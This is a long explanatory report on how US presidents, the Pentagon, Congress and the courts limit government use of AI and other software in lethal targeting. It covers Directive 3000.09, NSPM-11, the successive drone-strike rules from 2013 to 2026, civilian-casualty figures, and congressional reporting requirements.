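# Legal limits on government use of AI in lethal and other high-stakes decisions

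## Who can limit a government's use of lethal force, and by what instruments

Governments increasingly rely on software when they decide whom to kill, detain, watch or refuse a benefit. A president can limit that practice through orders to officials, a department through rules for its own staff, a legislature through statutes and conditions on public money, and states together through the international law that governs armed conflict. In the United States, where most of the evidence on the subject comes from, the main rule on weapons that select their own targets is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The department (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) first issued it in 2012. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a rewrite, while senators were trying to put parts of the existing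 text into statute. The kind of instrument that contains a limit therefore now matters in practice.

### Where software enters a strike

A strike on a suspected militant begins with finding him, which may mean searching many hours of drone video and intercepted calls. Analysts then have to confirm that the man they have found is the suspect. Someone recommends a strike, including which weapon to use and when. A commander, or in some periods the president, approves it, and an operator fires.

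Software can enter at nearly every one of these points. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which target to engage, even if the machine acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to the operator, prioritizes them, times the shot and guides the munition. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which describes humans as initiating actions at present but anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report.

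Final approval of a strike is only as reliable as the information the approver reads, because an error at an early stage can survive all the later ones. During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. NDTV put the estimated toll at 120 children. Neither outlet reported that AI had picked the school.

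Understanding the rules requires defining three terms. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which in its automatic mode detects incoming missiles and shoots at them, is an old example, even though a sailor can switch it off. A *decision-support system* finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not itself fire or decide. The network of AI agents that the Pentagon announced in June 2026, to give commanders information faster during targeting, is a decision-support system as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described it. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, which American forces used in the Iran operations. The government buys these models rather than building them. Nguyen's *What Trump's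 National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the United States as among the largest customers of a technology it cannot replicate or easily stop using.

People outside the Pentagon use the term "autonomous weapons" more loosely, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of any agreed meaning as a critical gap. A rule about weapons may not cover software that only makes recommendations. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems. When Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon about the rewrite, he asked about friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by the weapons themselves (Gallego, 2026).

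### The instruments and their rank

The fastest instrument is a presidential order, which a president can issue alone and which that president or any successor can revoke alone. It is the clearest example of executive self-restraint, meaning a limit that a government places on itself and can lift without anyone else's consent. Whether the order is called an executive order or a presidential directive hardly matters. The Department of Justice's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* treats the two as having the same substantive effect, and both stay in force after a change of administration until a president acts again.

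Presidents often reverse their predecessors' directives. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one rule, on what federal contractors had to tell their employees about joining unions, through four presidents. George H. W. Bush issued it, Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Each reversal came within about a month of an inauguration. Presidents also reverse national security policy this way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, ended President Joe Biden's memorandum on the same subject in one sentence. Biden's memorandum had lasted less than two years, since it dated from October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum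 Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

The public may not hear of such a change. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that the law requires executive orders to be published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but exempts those that bind only federal agencies and officials. A rule on how officers choose targets would fall within that exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* adds that presidential memoranda appear there only if the president determines that they have "general applicability and legal effect". The White House posted NSPM-11 on its website, but the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

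One step down are internal rules, the directives or manuals that a department issues to its own staff and can amend or waive. The deputy secretary of defense approved the current Directive 3000.09, and the department's leadership can change it without asking Congress. The president can also order a change, as Trump did, with a deadline of 90 days. Pentagon directives normally come up for renewal, revision or cancellation every ten years, according to Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, but NSPM-11 replaces that with a yearly review for Directive 3000.09. Narrower changes are faster still. In a memo of September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers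 to Counter-UAS Employment*.

Internal rules also differ in authority. The Pentagon set out its six tenets of "responsible AI" in a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO, the auditor that works for Congress), says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that a memo is "not a department instruction", only a signal of what the department wants done. Not all internal rules are public. Anyone can read Directive 3000.09, but the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine without public disclosure, and the latest public version dates from 2018. An internal rule also binds only the department that issues it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency,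 which has also flown armed drones.

A statute ranks above both. Congress enacts it with the president's signature, or with two-thirds of each chamber over a veto, and only another statute can remove it. *Codification* means writing an existing policy into a statute, which gives the policy the same protection. Where a statute and a presidential order conflict, the statute normally prevails, although presidents sometimes claim a constitutional power that Congress cannot limit. The votes and the text are public, apart from classified annexes. Passing a statute can be slow. Congress makes most defense policy through a yearly law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act for fiscal year 2027 as facing an uncertain future in mid-November, six weeks into that fiscal year.

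Congress can also leave a decision to the executive but require the executive to report it. *Congressional review* covers duties to notify, report to or brief Congress, and the powers Congress can use in response. A plan for a new military command for autonomous systems shows how executive and congressional powers combine. According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Hegseth's memo of September 30, 2026 was enough to put an office in charge of planning. The president can create the command under an existing statute but must notify Congress within 60 days. Its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require new legislation.

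An appropriation is also a statute, but a short-lived one. The executive may not spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so Congress can in principle stop a weapon or an operation by refusing to fund it. The draft defense bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) covers a single fiscal year, and a condition in such a bill ordinarily lapses with the year unless Congress renews it. One item in the draft provides about $56 billion for active-duty Army personnel. No single strike would be visible in an account that large, so to limit strikes Congress has to expressly ban the use of funds for a stated purpose. When Congress cannot agree on a new bill, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which continues funding largely on the old terms. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* records that the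 military spent all of fiscal year 2025 under one, for the first time in its history.

States make the law of armed conflict together, by treaty and by consistent practice that they accept as binding, so no government can amend it alone. A government that withdraws from a treaty is still bound by customary rules. The core rules on targeting forbid attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. Changing the law takes years and mostly happens in the open, as with the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons that Human Rights Watch supports. In American law a ratified treaty ranks with statutes, but drone crews apply the law of armed conflict day to day through internal rules. The Department of Defense requires a legal review of whether each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon is consistent with the law of war, and its targeting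 doctrine holds commanders responsible for following that law. Governments also dispute where the law applies, since a strike on a militant far from any battlefield may not be part of a war.

### Five tests of a limit

A limit's legal rank does not determine how well it works, because a statute can be vague and a department can enforce a precise rule well. Five questions are useful for comparing limits.

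A limit is harder to remove when more people have to agree to remove it. Depending on the limit, that may take a deputy secretary, a president, or majorities in both chambers of Congress plus a president.

When a limit is loosely worded, officials can endorse it while disagreeing about what it requires. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop". Yet CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, had pointed out that the directive contained no such requirement and that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy. The standard in the 2023 text is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is different and more flexible.

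Outsiders may be unable to detect a breach of Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials' approval for certain autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss that process for any particular weapon. Kahn notes that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. An outsider could not tell whether no weapon had needed the review or one had skipped it.

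NSPM-11 gives nobody a right to enforce it in court against the government, under a closing clause common in presidential documents. Enforcement therefore falls to the executive's own staff, who may be few. The GAO found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

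Nearly every limit allows exceptions, so the terms of those exceptions matter. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary waive the rule in a given case for "urgent military need". The waiver paragraph sets no time limit and does not require notifying anyone. The executive can write tighter exceptions, as it did in NSPM-11 on a different matter. That memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and an agency head who makes an exception must limit it to a year and report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

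### Discretion or statute

People who would leave the limits to presidents and departments argue first that the technology changes quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be outdated six months after its adoption, and Congress often needs longer than that to pass a defense bill. The White House complains in NSPM-11 that "undue bureaucracy" slowed American adoption while competitors fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. On this view, a limit that binds only one side puts that side's soldiers at risk. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth applies the same reasoning to individual commanders, who must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. Secrecy matters too, because an enemy who knows exactly when a weapon must wait for a human can try to attack during the wait. Officials also have their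 own reasons to be careful. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official under Biden, is not especially worried about the new rewrite because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably.

Those who want a statute answer that a limit one person can lift is least reliable when that person is under the most pressure to lift it, and they can point to the short life of Biden's memorandum. They also appeal to public consent. Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill people and therefore easier to go to war. If he is right, the public has a claim to see the choice made openly, which did not happen with the targeting doctrine. A statute can also give courts, auditors and congressional committees a standard to hold officials to, while an internal rule leaves the department to judge itself. Senator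 Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat behind some of the AI provisions in the Senate's defense bill, does not believe that current law is keeping up with the technology. Horowitz, though confident in the military, also sees a role for Congress in passing legislation that would put a human at the center of any decision to use force.

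## Presidential rules for drone strikes, 2013 to 2026

American drone strikes away from battlefields are the best-documented case of presidents limiting their own use of lethal force. The United States carried out the first one in Yemen in 2002, and the CIA began striking in Pakistan two years later. Barack Obama oversaw more strikes in his first year than George W. Bush had in eight years, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama’s covert drone war in numbers* (2017). In May 2013 Obama put the procedure for approving strikes into a written rule. Donald Trump replaced it in 2017, Joe Biden replaced Trump's rule in 2022, and Trump reinstated his rule in January 2025. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. Censored copies of all three rules are now public.

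### The 2013 procedure

Obama's rule was the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), better known as the Presidential Policy Guidance. It covered killings and captures of terrorism suspects outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities", a label that in 2016 applied to Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. An agency that wanted to carry out strikes first had to propose a plan that stated its aims, its basis in international law, how long the authority would last and which strike and surveillance assets it might use. Lawyers at the agency and the White House reviewed the plan, followed by a committee of the departments' deputy heads and then a committee of their heads, known as principals. The president then decided whether to approve it.

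Choosing a person to kill was a separate process. Several departments could suggest a name, but only an agency that carried out strikes could nominate someone, and only after its general counsel had confirmed that he was a lawful target. The agency then wrote a profile, which had to identify gaps in the intelligence and any reports that contradicted the case. The National Counterterrorism Center wrote its own assessment. White House and agency lawyers had to consult the Justice Department on every nomination, and the Justice Department had to write its own legal analysis if the target was American.

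As a matter of policy, a lawful target also had to pose "a continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". The deputies had to ask whether they could confidently conclude this, given any credible information that cast doubt on it, and whether something short of killing would reduce the threat.

The head of the nominating agency could approve a name if all the principals agreed and the president had been told, but could not delegate the decision. Names went to the president when the principals disagreed or when the target was American.

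Even after approval, officials could strike only with near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. They also had to judge that capture was not feasible at that time, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed. The rule on civilians is much stricter than the "excessive harm" test in the law of armed conflict. But the White House left the agencies to write the procedures for assessing near certainty. The Intercept's *White House finally releases its playbook for killing and capturing terror suspects* (2016) pointed out that the published text does not reveal what kind of intelligence officials needed.

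Within 48 hours of a strike, the agency had to report in writing on the operation, the combatants killed or wounded, and any collateral damage. Officials reviewed the list of approved targets every year.

The exceptions were wide. For a "fleeting opportunity", an agency could take a modified plan straight to the president, though the plan still had to meet the near-certainty standard "absent extraordinary circumstances". The president could also approve a lawful strike outside the guidance, for instance against someone who threatened another country's people. The limits did not apply in areas of active hostilities, which the executive itself defined. Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8* describes how the Obama administration exempted Libya from the limits, and the United States declared 495 strikes there between August and early December 2016. The Wall Street Journal reported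 in 2015 that Obama had secretly relaxed the imminent-threat requirement for CIA strikes in Pakistan, then the main theater of the campaign.

### What the successors kept and dropped

Trump replaced the 2013 rules with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* in 2017, and Biden replaced those with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* in October 2022.

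| | Obama, 2013 | Trump, 2017 (reinstated 2025) | Biden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Outside areas of active hostilities | Anywhere abroad | Outside areas of active hostilities, which the president designates in writing |
| Who must pose a threat | The individual | The group | The individual |
| Who approves | Agency head if principals agree; otherwise the president | President for new groups and some other cases; agencies then strike within approved "operating principles" | President, for each country plan and each named person |
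| Target's presence or identity | Near certainty of presence | Standard censored | Near certainty of membership in an approved group; standard for individual identity censored |
| No harm to civilians | Near certainty | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Capture | Kill only if capture is not feasible | "Generally preferred"; agency judges whether it is practical | Kill only if capture is not feasible |
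| Report after a strike | 48 hours | 14 days after the operation or campaign | 48 hours, then a full report within 7 days |
| Time until the text became public | Over 3 years | About 3½ years | Almost 9 months |

The near-certainty standard for civilians survived every change of president, at least on paper. Officials reviewed people one at a time under Obama and Biden, but Trump's main change, in 2017, was to let them approve operating principles for "a persistent campaign". Each proposal specified the level at which individual strikes would then be approved. Agencies could also use the proposal to request departures from the policy standards, including the one on civilians, if they gave a justification. The uncensored passages do not reserve all such departures for the president. Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed* also describes the rules as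 flexible about exceptions.

Biden suspended the 2017 rules while deciding how to replace them. The memorandum that followed was stricter than Obama's in one respect, because it required the president to approve every named target. It still allowed "variances", which the president could grant case by case or in advance within a country plan. The memorandum lists "near certainty" among its defined terms, but the released copy omits the definition.

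Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on January 30, 2025, and reinstated the 2017 text, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The following month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a further directive at a meeting with commanders from Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the directive let commanders target a wider range of people with less oversight from above. A senior defense official told CBS that the faster process could weaken terrorist groups sooner but raised the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths. In Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), another official explained that military leaders thought the Biden White House had been too involved and too slow when a target was about to disappear.

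### What the public could see

The White House released a fact sheet with the main standards as soon as Obama approved the guidance in 2013. The government released the full text on August 5, 2016, in response to a lawsuit, leaving the public less than six months of his presidency to compare it with practice. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that sued for the Trump administration's 2017 rules, the administration would not acknowledge that they existed until a federal court ruled in September 2020 that it could not keep their existence secret. The Biden administration suspended those rules, then published them in 2021. In 2025 the public learned from a leak that the rules had been loosened, which Hegseth confirmed with a one-word post.

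Obama did create one regular source of public information. Section 3 of *Executive Order 13732* (2016) required a public report by May 1 each year on strikes and deaths outside areas of active hostilities. The order also committed agencies to investigate reports of civilian casualties and acknowledge American responsibility for them. Time reported that the Trump administration ignored the 2018 deadline. In March 2019, Trump revoked section 3 through Executive Order 13862 (Federal Register, 2019), on the grounds that Congress had since required similar reports from the Pentagon. That was fair for the military's strikes, but an article in Just Security objected that the Pentagon's reports do not cover strikes by other agencies, so the revocation left CIA strikes without a public reporting requirement.

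The rest of the order is still in force, and the Department of War (2026) cites it as current guidance in a June report, but the department has been losing the means to follow it. The Pentagon's center for protecting civilians had nine people at the end of fiscal year 2025, down from about 40 according to Lawfare. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that the department had also stopped paying for its civilian-harm database and stopped convening the committee in charge of the work.

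### Strikes on unidentified people

A *signature strike* targets people whose names the attackers do not know but whose behavior fits a pattern, such as training at a militant camp. The 2013 guidance has a section on "terrorist targets other than identified" high-value terrorists, but it does not use the term "signature strike". The section's uncensored examples are vehicle bombs and explosives stores. Officials still needed near certainty, but only that a lawful target was present, and they had to explain why striking unnamed targets was necessary. Trump's rules no longer required proposals to separate named targets from others. Biden's rules treated any unnamed target as a variance that needed the president's approval.

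In January 2015 a CIA strike on an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan killed two aid workers held hostage there, Warren Weinstein, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian. The CIA had not known exactly who was inside. The White House said afterward that officials had met the near-certainty standard but had been wrong.

The best publicly documented example of how such a mistake happens is the strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport. American drone crews followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting the error.

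Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, meaning that the team read what it saw as support for what it already believed. Surveillance video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss. Nobody was disciplined, but his recommendations included steps to counter confirmation bias in the strike team.

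The military treated the Kabul strike as self-defense, and the 2017 rules do not apply when American or partner forces are defending themselves. Said's findings are still a problem for any rule built on near certainty, because that standard describes how sure officials must be, and the people following Ahmadi were sure. The 2013 procedure also required a profile that included contrary evidence and an assessment by people outside the operation, but those come before approval, often long before anyone is watching a particular car.

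### Counting strikes and deaths

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published two sets of official figures. *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) counts 473 strikes from January 20, 2009 to the end of 2015, which killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. It has no breakdown by year or country. *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) adds 53 strikes and one non-combatant death for 2016. The 2016 total cannot include the 495 strikes in Libya that year, so it covers only part of what most people would call the drone war.

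The think tank New America counts strikes and civilian deaths by year and country. The table uses its data as reproduced in Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016), with civilian deaths in parentheses after the number of strikes. A few of the strikes did not involve drones.

| Year | Pakistan | Yemen | Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54 (57–67) | 2 (41) | 1 (0) |
| 2010 | 100 (14–19) | 1 (4–6) | 0 (0) |
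| 2011 | 72 (49–63) | 12 (4) | 4 (0) |
| 2012 | 48 (4–5) | 56 (16) | 2 (0) |
| 2013 | 26 (3–5) | 25 (17–21) | 2 (0) |
| 2014 | 22 (0) | 17 (5) | 3 (0) |
| 2015 | 10 (2) | 24 (0) | 5 (0) |
| 2016, to June 9 | 3 (0) | 16 (0) | 9 (0–3) |

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the period covered by the first official release, about six times the official range. Over Obama's two terms, it counted 257 to 634 civilians killed in Pakistan, 124 to 161 in Yemen and 3 to 12 in Somalia.

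Part of the difference comes from who counts as a civilian. ODNI argues that the government has intelligence that some people outsiders list as civilians belonged to armed groups. It denies treating every military-aged man near a target as a combatant, and it includes in its range people whose status it could not establish. Outside groups rely mostly on press reports and sometimes on field research. The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People* explains that press reports can mislead in both directions, because militants have exaggerated civilian deaths and denied losing commanders. The counts also cover different kinds of action. *US Forces in Somalia*, from the British monitoring group Airwars, includes helicopters, gunships and naval bombardment, and counts alleged actions as well as declared ones.

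Secret intelligence may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. By mid-2016 the Bureau had identified by name 213 civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama, according to Truthout's *Obama Drone Casualty Numbers a Fraction of Those Recorded by the Bureau*. That is nearly twice the government's highest figure for all countries combined. The government either classed many of these people as combatants or missed them, but outsiders cannot check which because it published only a total. For 2016 the government reported no discrepancy with credible outside reports, although the Bureau counted three to five civilians killed in Somalia alone.

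### Did the rules reduce the deaths?

On New America's low estimates, civilian deaths fell from about 54 per 100 strikes in 2009–2012 to about 9 in 2014–2015. This drop is weak evidence that the 2013 guidance reduced civilian deaths, because the rate had already fallen to about 18 in 2010 and was about 19 in 2012. The number of strikes in Pakistan had also been falling since 2010. Much of the apparent improvement comes from the high starting point, especially a single strike in Yemen in December 2009 that accounts for all 41 of that country's civilian deaths that year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that civilian deaths per strike in Pakistan were already far lower under Obama than under Bush.

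Factors other than the rules may also have reduced deaths. Strikes in Pakistan fell steeply, which would lower deaths under any rules. The Bureau thought the reason for the fall was unclear, and pointed to a Pakistani ground offensive that drove militants into Afghanistan, a six-month pause for peace talks and the possibility that the United States had run out of targets. Better surveillance and more experience may have improved practice regardless of the guidance. The guidance also did not prevent a drone attack on a wedding convoy in Yemen in December 2013, which reportedly killed 6 to 15 civilians, according to an archived Bureau review at Airwars.

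Somalia is a somewhat better test because the rules there loosened, tightened and loosened again. The United States carried out 48 strikes there under Obama and 51 under Biden, according to figures quoted by Common Dreams, compared with 219 in Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). Africa Command's annual figures, reported in Sampson's *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (2026), were 16 in 2022, 18 in 2023 and 10 in 2024, then 124 in 2025. The United States had carried out at least 104 more by December 1, 2026, according to Dave DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

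That pattern is hard to attribute to chance, but it does not isolate the effect of the rules, since a president who wants more strikes will both loosen the rules and order more strikes. Some strikes also fall outside the rules, such as one on April 1, 2025 that Africa Command described as collective self-defense, according to New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes*. At most, the Somali record supports the conclusion that the level of approval matters more than the wording on civilians, because the near-certainty clause was in force in all of these periods while the number of strikes changed more than tenfold.

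It is much harder to establish whether civilian deaths rose in proportion. New America estimates that strikes in Somalia killed 6 to 31 civilians during Trump's first term, while Airwars puts the total since 2007 at 92 to 167. In 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

### Why presidents bind themselves

*The Credible Executive* (2007), by the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, offers a reason for a president to write rules that he can cancel at will. Voters and legislators cannot easily tell a president who will use power well from one who will abuse it, so they may deny both the discretion that a well-meaning president needs. A well-meaning president can set himself apart by accepting limits that an abusive one would find too restrictive. He gives up some freedom but gains trust, which gives him more room to act.

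Obama's record partly fits the theory. He announced the 2013 standards in a speech, and the White House (2016) presented the later casualty figures as a way to increase public confidence. The theory also explains why the rules were so easy to undo. Rules that signal one president's motives give no information about the next president's, so a successor has no reason to keep accepting the limits.

The secrecy is harder to explain, because rules cannot reassure people who cannot read them. Most of the 2013 procedure stayed secret for three years, and Trump's rules stayed secret for his whole first term. Yet the 2017 text refers to the "credibility" of American strikes and to the example they set for other countries. Its intended audience may have been allied governments or members of Congress with access to classified briefings. A simpler explanation is that these texts are mainly management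 tools. Obama and Biden used them to give the White House more control over decisions, and Trump used them to return decisions to commanders.

The limits were also easy to escape, which weakens them as signals. Obama kept the power to approve strikes outside his guidance, and Trump's rules reserve "the prerogative to authorize action inconsistent with this guidance". Breaking such a promise hurts a president only if people find out and care. DeCamp writes that the current campaign in Somalia gets almost no coverage in the American media, so a president gains little trust by showing restraint there.

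## Congress and the courts in the drone program

The presidential rules on drone strikes limited a power that came mainly from a statute Congress passed three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Presidents of both parties later relied on that statute to strike groups that had not existed when it passed. Congress later required several kinds of reports about strikes but never wrote a standard for choosing targets into law. Relatives of people killed by drones asked the courts to rule on particular strikes, but lost.

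### The 2001 authorization

*Public Law 107-40* (2001), usually called the Authorization for Use of Military Force, allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or harbored those who did. Congress passed it on September 14 and President George W. Bush signed it four days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks*. Only one member of either chamber voted no. The White House had first asked for power to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression, but Congress refused. The law limits force to those behind the attacks, but it names no enemy or country and has no end date.

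The executive stretched the 2001 authorization to use force by applying it to "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the text. In 2012 Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's general counsel, defined an associated force as an organized armed group that has joined the fight alongside al-Qaeda and is fighting the United States or its partners. Congress had accepted the phrase in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2012, but only for detaining prisoners. The Obama administration used this reasoning to strike al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, a group in Yemen that took its present form in 2009. In Somalia it at first claimed authority to strike only those members of the militant group al-Shabaab who also had a role in al-Qaeda, but in late 2016 it extended the claim to the whole group.

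The administration needed a different legal argument for fighting the Islamic State, because al-Qaeda had publicly broken with the group in early 2014. Its lawyers argued that the Islamic State had begun as al-Qaeda in Iraq, which American forces had fought for years, and that a split between the two groups' leaders could not end the president's power to fight it. Obama asked Congress for a new authorization in February 2015, but neither chamber voted on it. Congress did fund the campaign, and the administration cited that funding as a sign of approval. Nathan Smith, an Army captain deployed in support of the campaign, sued in 2016 for a ruling on whether the war was lawful. A federal judge dismissed the case, partly on the ground that it raised a political question, and an appeals court later found the case moot.

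In 2017 the House Appropriations Committee voted to repeal the authorization, but Republican leaders removed the provision before the bill reached the floor. That September, the Senate voted 61 to 36 to set aside a similar proposal. Supporters of codification want limits on force written into law because laws are hard to repeal, but the same difficulty has kept this authorization in place.

### What the executive has to report

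Five channels carry information about strikes to Congress. The last grew out of the intelligence committees' own practice, and statutes created the other four.

| Channel | What triggers it | Who sees it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert-action finding (50 U.S.C. 3093) | The president approves a covert action | Intelligence committees, or in rare cases eight congressional leaders | Normally before the action starts |
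| Notice of a sensitive military operation (10 U.S.C. 130f) | Certain lethal and capture operations | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterward |
| Legal-framework report (50 U.S.C. 1549) | The calendar, and any change to the framework | Several committees; the public gets the unclassified part of the yearly report | March 1; changes within 30 days |
| Civilian-casualty report (section 1057 of the FY2018 NDAA) | The calendar | Defense committees and the public | May 1 |
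| Review of strikes by the intelligence committees | Each CIA strike | Committee members and cleared staff | Soon after the strike, with monthly meetings |

A covert action is an operation to influence conditions abroad in which the government means to hide its role. The president must first find in writing that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding can follow within 48 hours, but a finding cannot approve something that has already happened, according to PolicyRisk's *Presidential Approval and Reporting of Covert Actions*. Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, approval by the congressional intelligence committees is expressly not a condition for starting an intelligence activity. Members who object can protest in private or try to cut the operation's funding in the classified part of the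 annual intelligence bill.

CIA drone strikes fell under this statute. The decision to begin a program triggers it, so a single finding can cover years of strikes. On September 17, 2001, President Bush reportedly signed the finding that authorized the CIA's campaign against al-Qaeda.

The best-known failure to report on time predates the drone program. On January 17, 1986, President Ronald Reagan signed a finding for secret missile transfers to Iran and withheld it from the committees. Several months later, the CIA's director agreed to give the Senate committee advance notice of first shipments of significant military equipment in continuing operations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The committees learned of the Iran sales when the press exposed them that November, and Congress tightened the reporting law in 1991.

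Strikes that the military carries out under its own authority generally fall outside the covert-action statute. Congress added a separate notification requirement for them in the defense act for fiscal year 2014. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2017) requires the secretary of defense to give written notice within 48 hours after an operation. Before a 2016 amendment, the notice only had to be prompt. According to amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, the definition of a sensitive military operation depended largely on whether it took place outside "a declared theater of active armed conflict". That boundary depended on how an area was labeled, much like the "areas of active hostilities" in Obama's rules. The committees can summon officials or change the law in response, but only after the strike. Because the notices are normally classified,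 outsiders cannot check whether they arrive on time.

In December 2016, Obama voluntarily published the first legal-framework report, which explained the government's legal reasons for using force. A year later, Congress made such a report mandatory. The report must explain changes in law and policy, which helps members of Congress question officials, but Congress has no power to reject a change. In 2025, the public learned of Trump's looser strike rules through a leak, with no early warning from the report.

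The Pentagon's casualty report lists operations that killed or injured civilians, with dates, places and estimated numbers. It lets members of Congress and outside groups compare official figures with their own. Congress set no penalty for late reports. The first appeared in June 2018, a month late, and the figures for 2021 came out in late September 2022, almost five months late.

In February 2013, Senator Dianne Feinstein, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described how the committee reviewed drone strikes. She said it received notice with key details shortly after each strike, and its staff had held 35 monthly meetings over about three years to review the records. They asked about the strikes' legality and precision and the care taken to avoid civilian deaths. Staff from the House and Senate committees also went to CIA headquarters to watch video of strikes. Nobody outside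 the committees can judge how complete the records given to staff were.

### The lawsuits

In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials described as a leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington dismissed the case. He held that the father had no standing to sue for his adult son, because Anwar could have presented himself peacefully and sought access to the courts but had shown no wish to do so. Bates also held that a court could not decide in advance whether a person abroad threatened national security seriously enough to justify killing him. He called the result "somewhat unsettling" and left the merits to "another day or another (non-judicial) forum".

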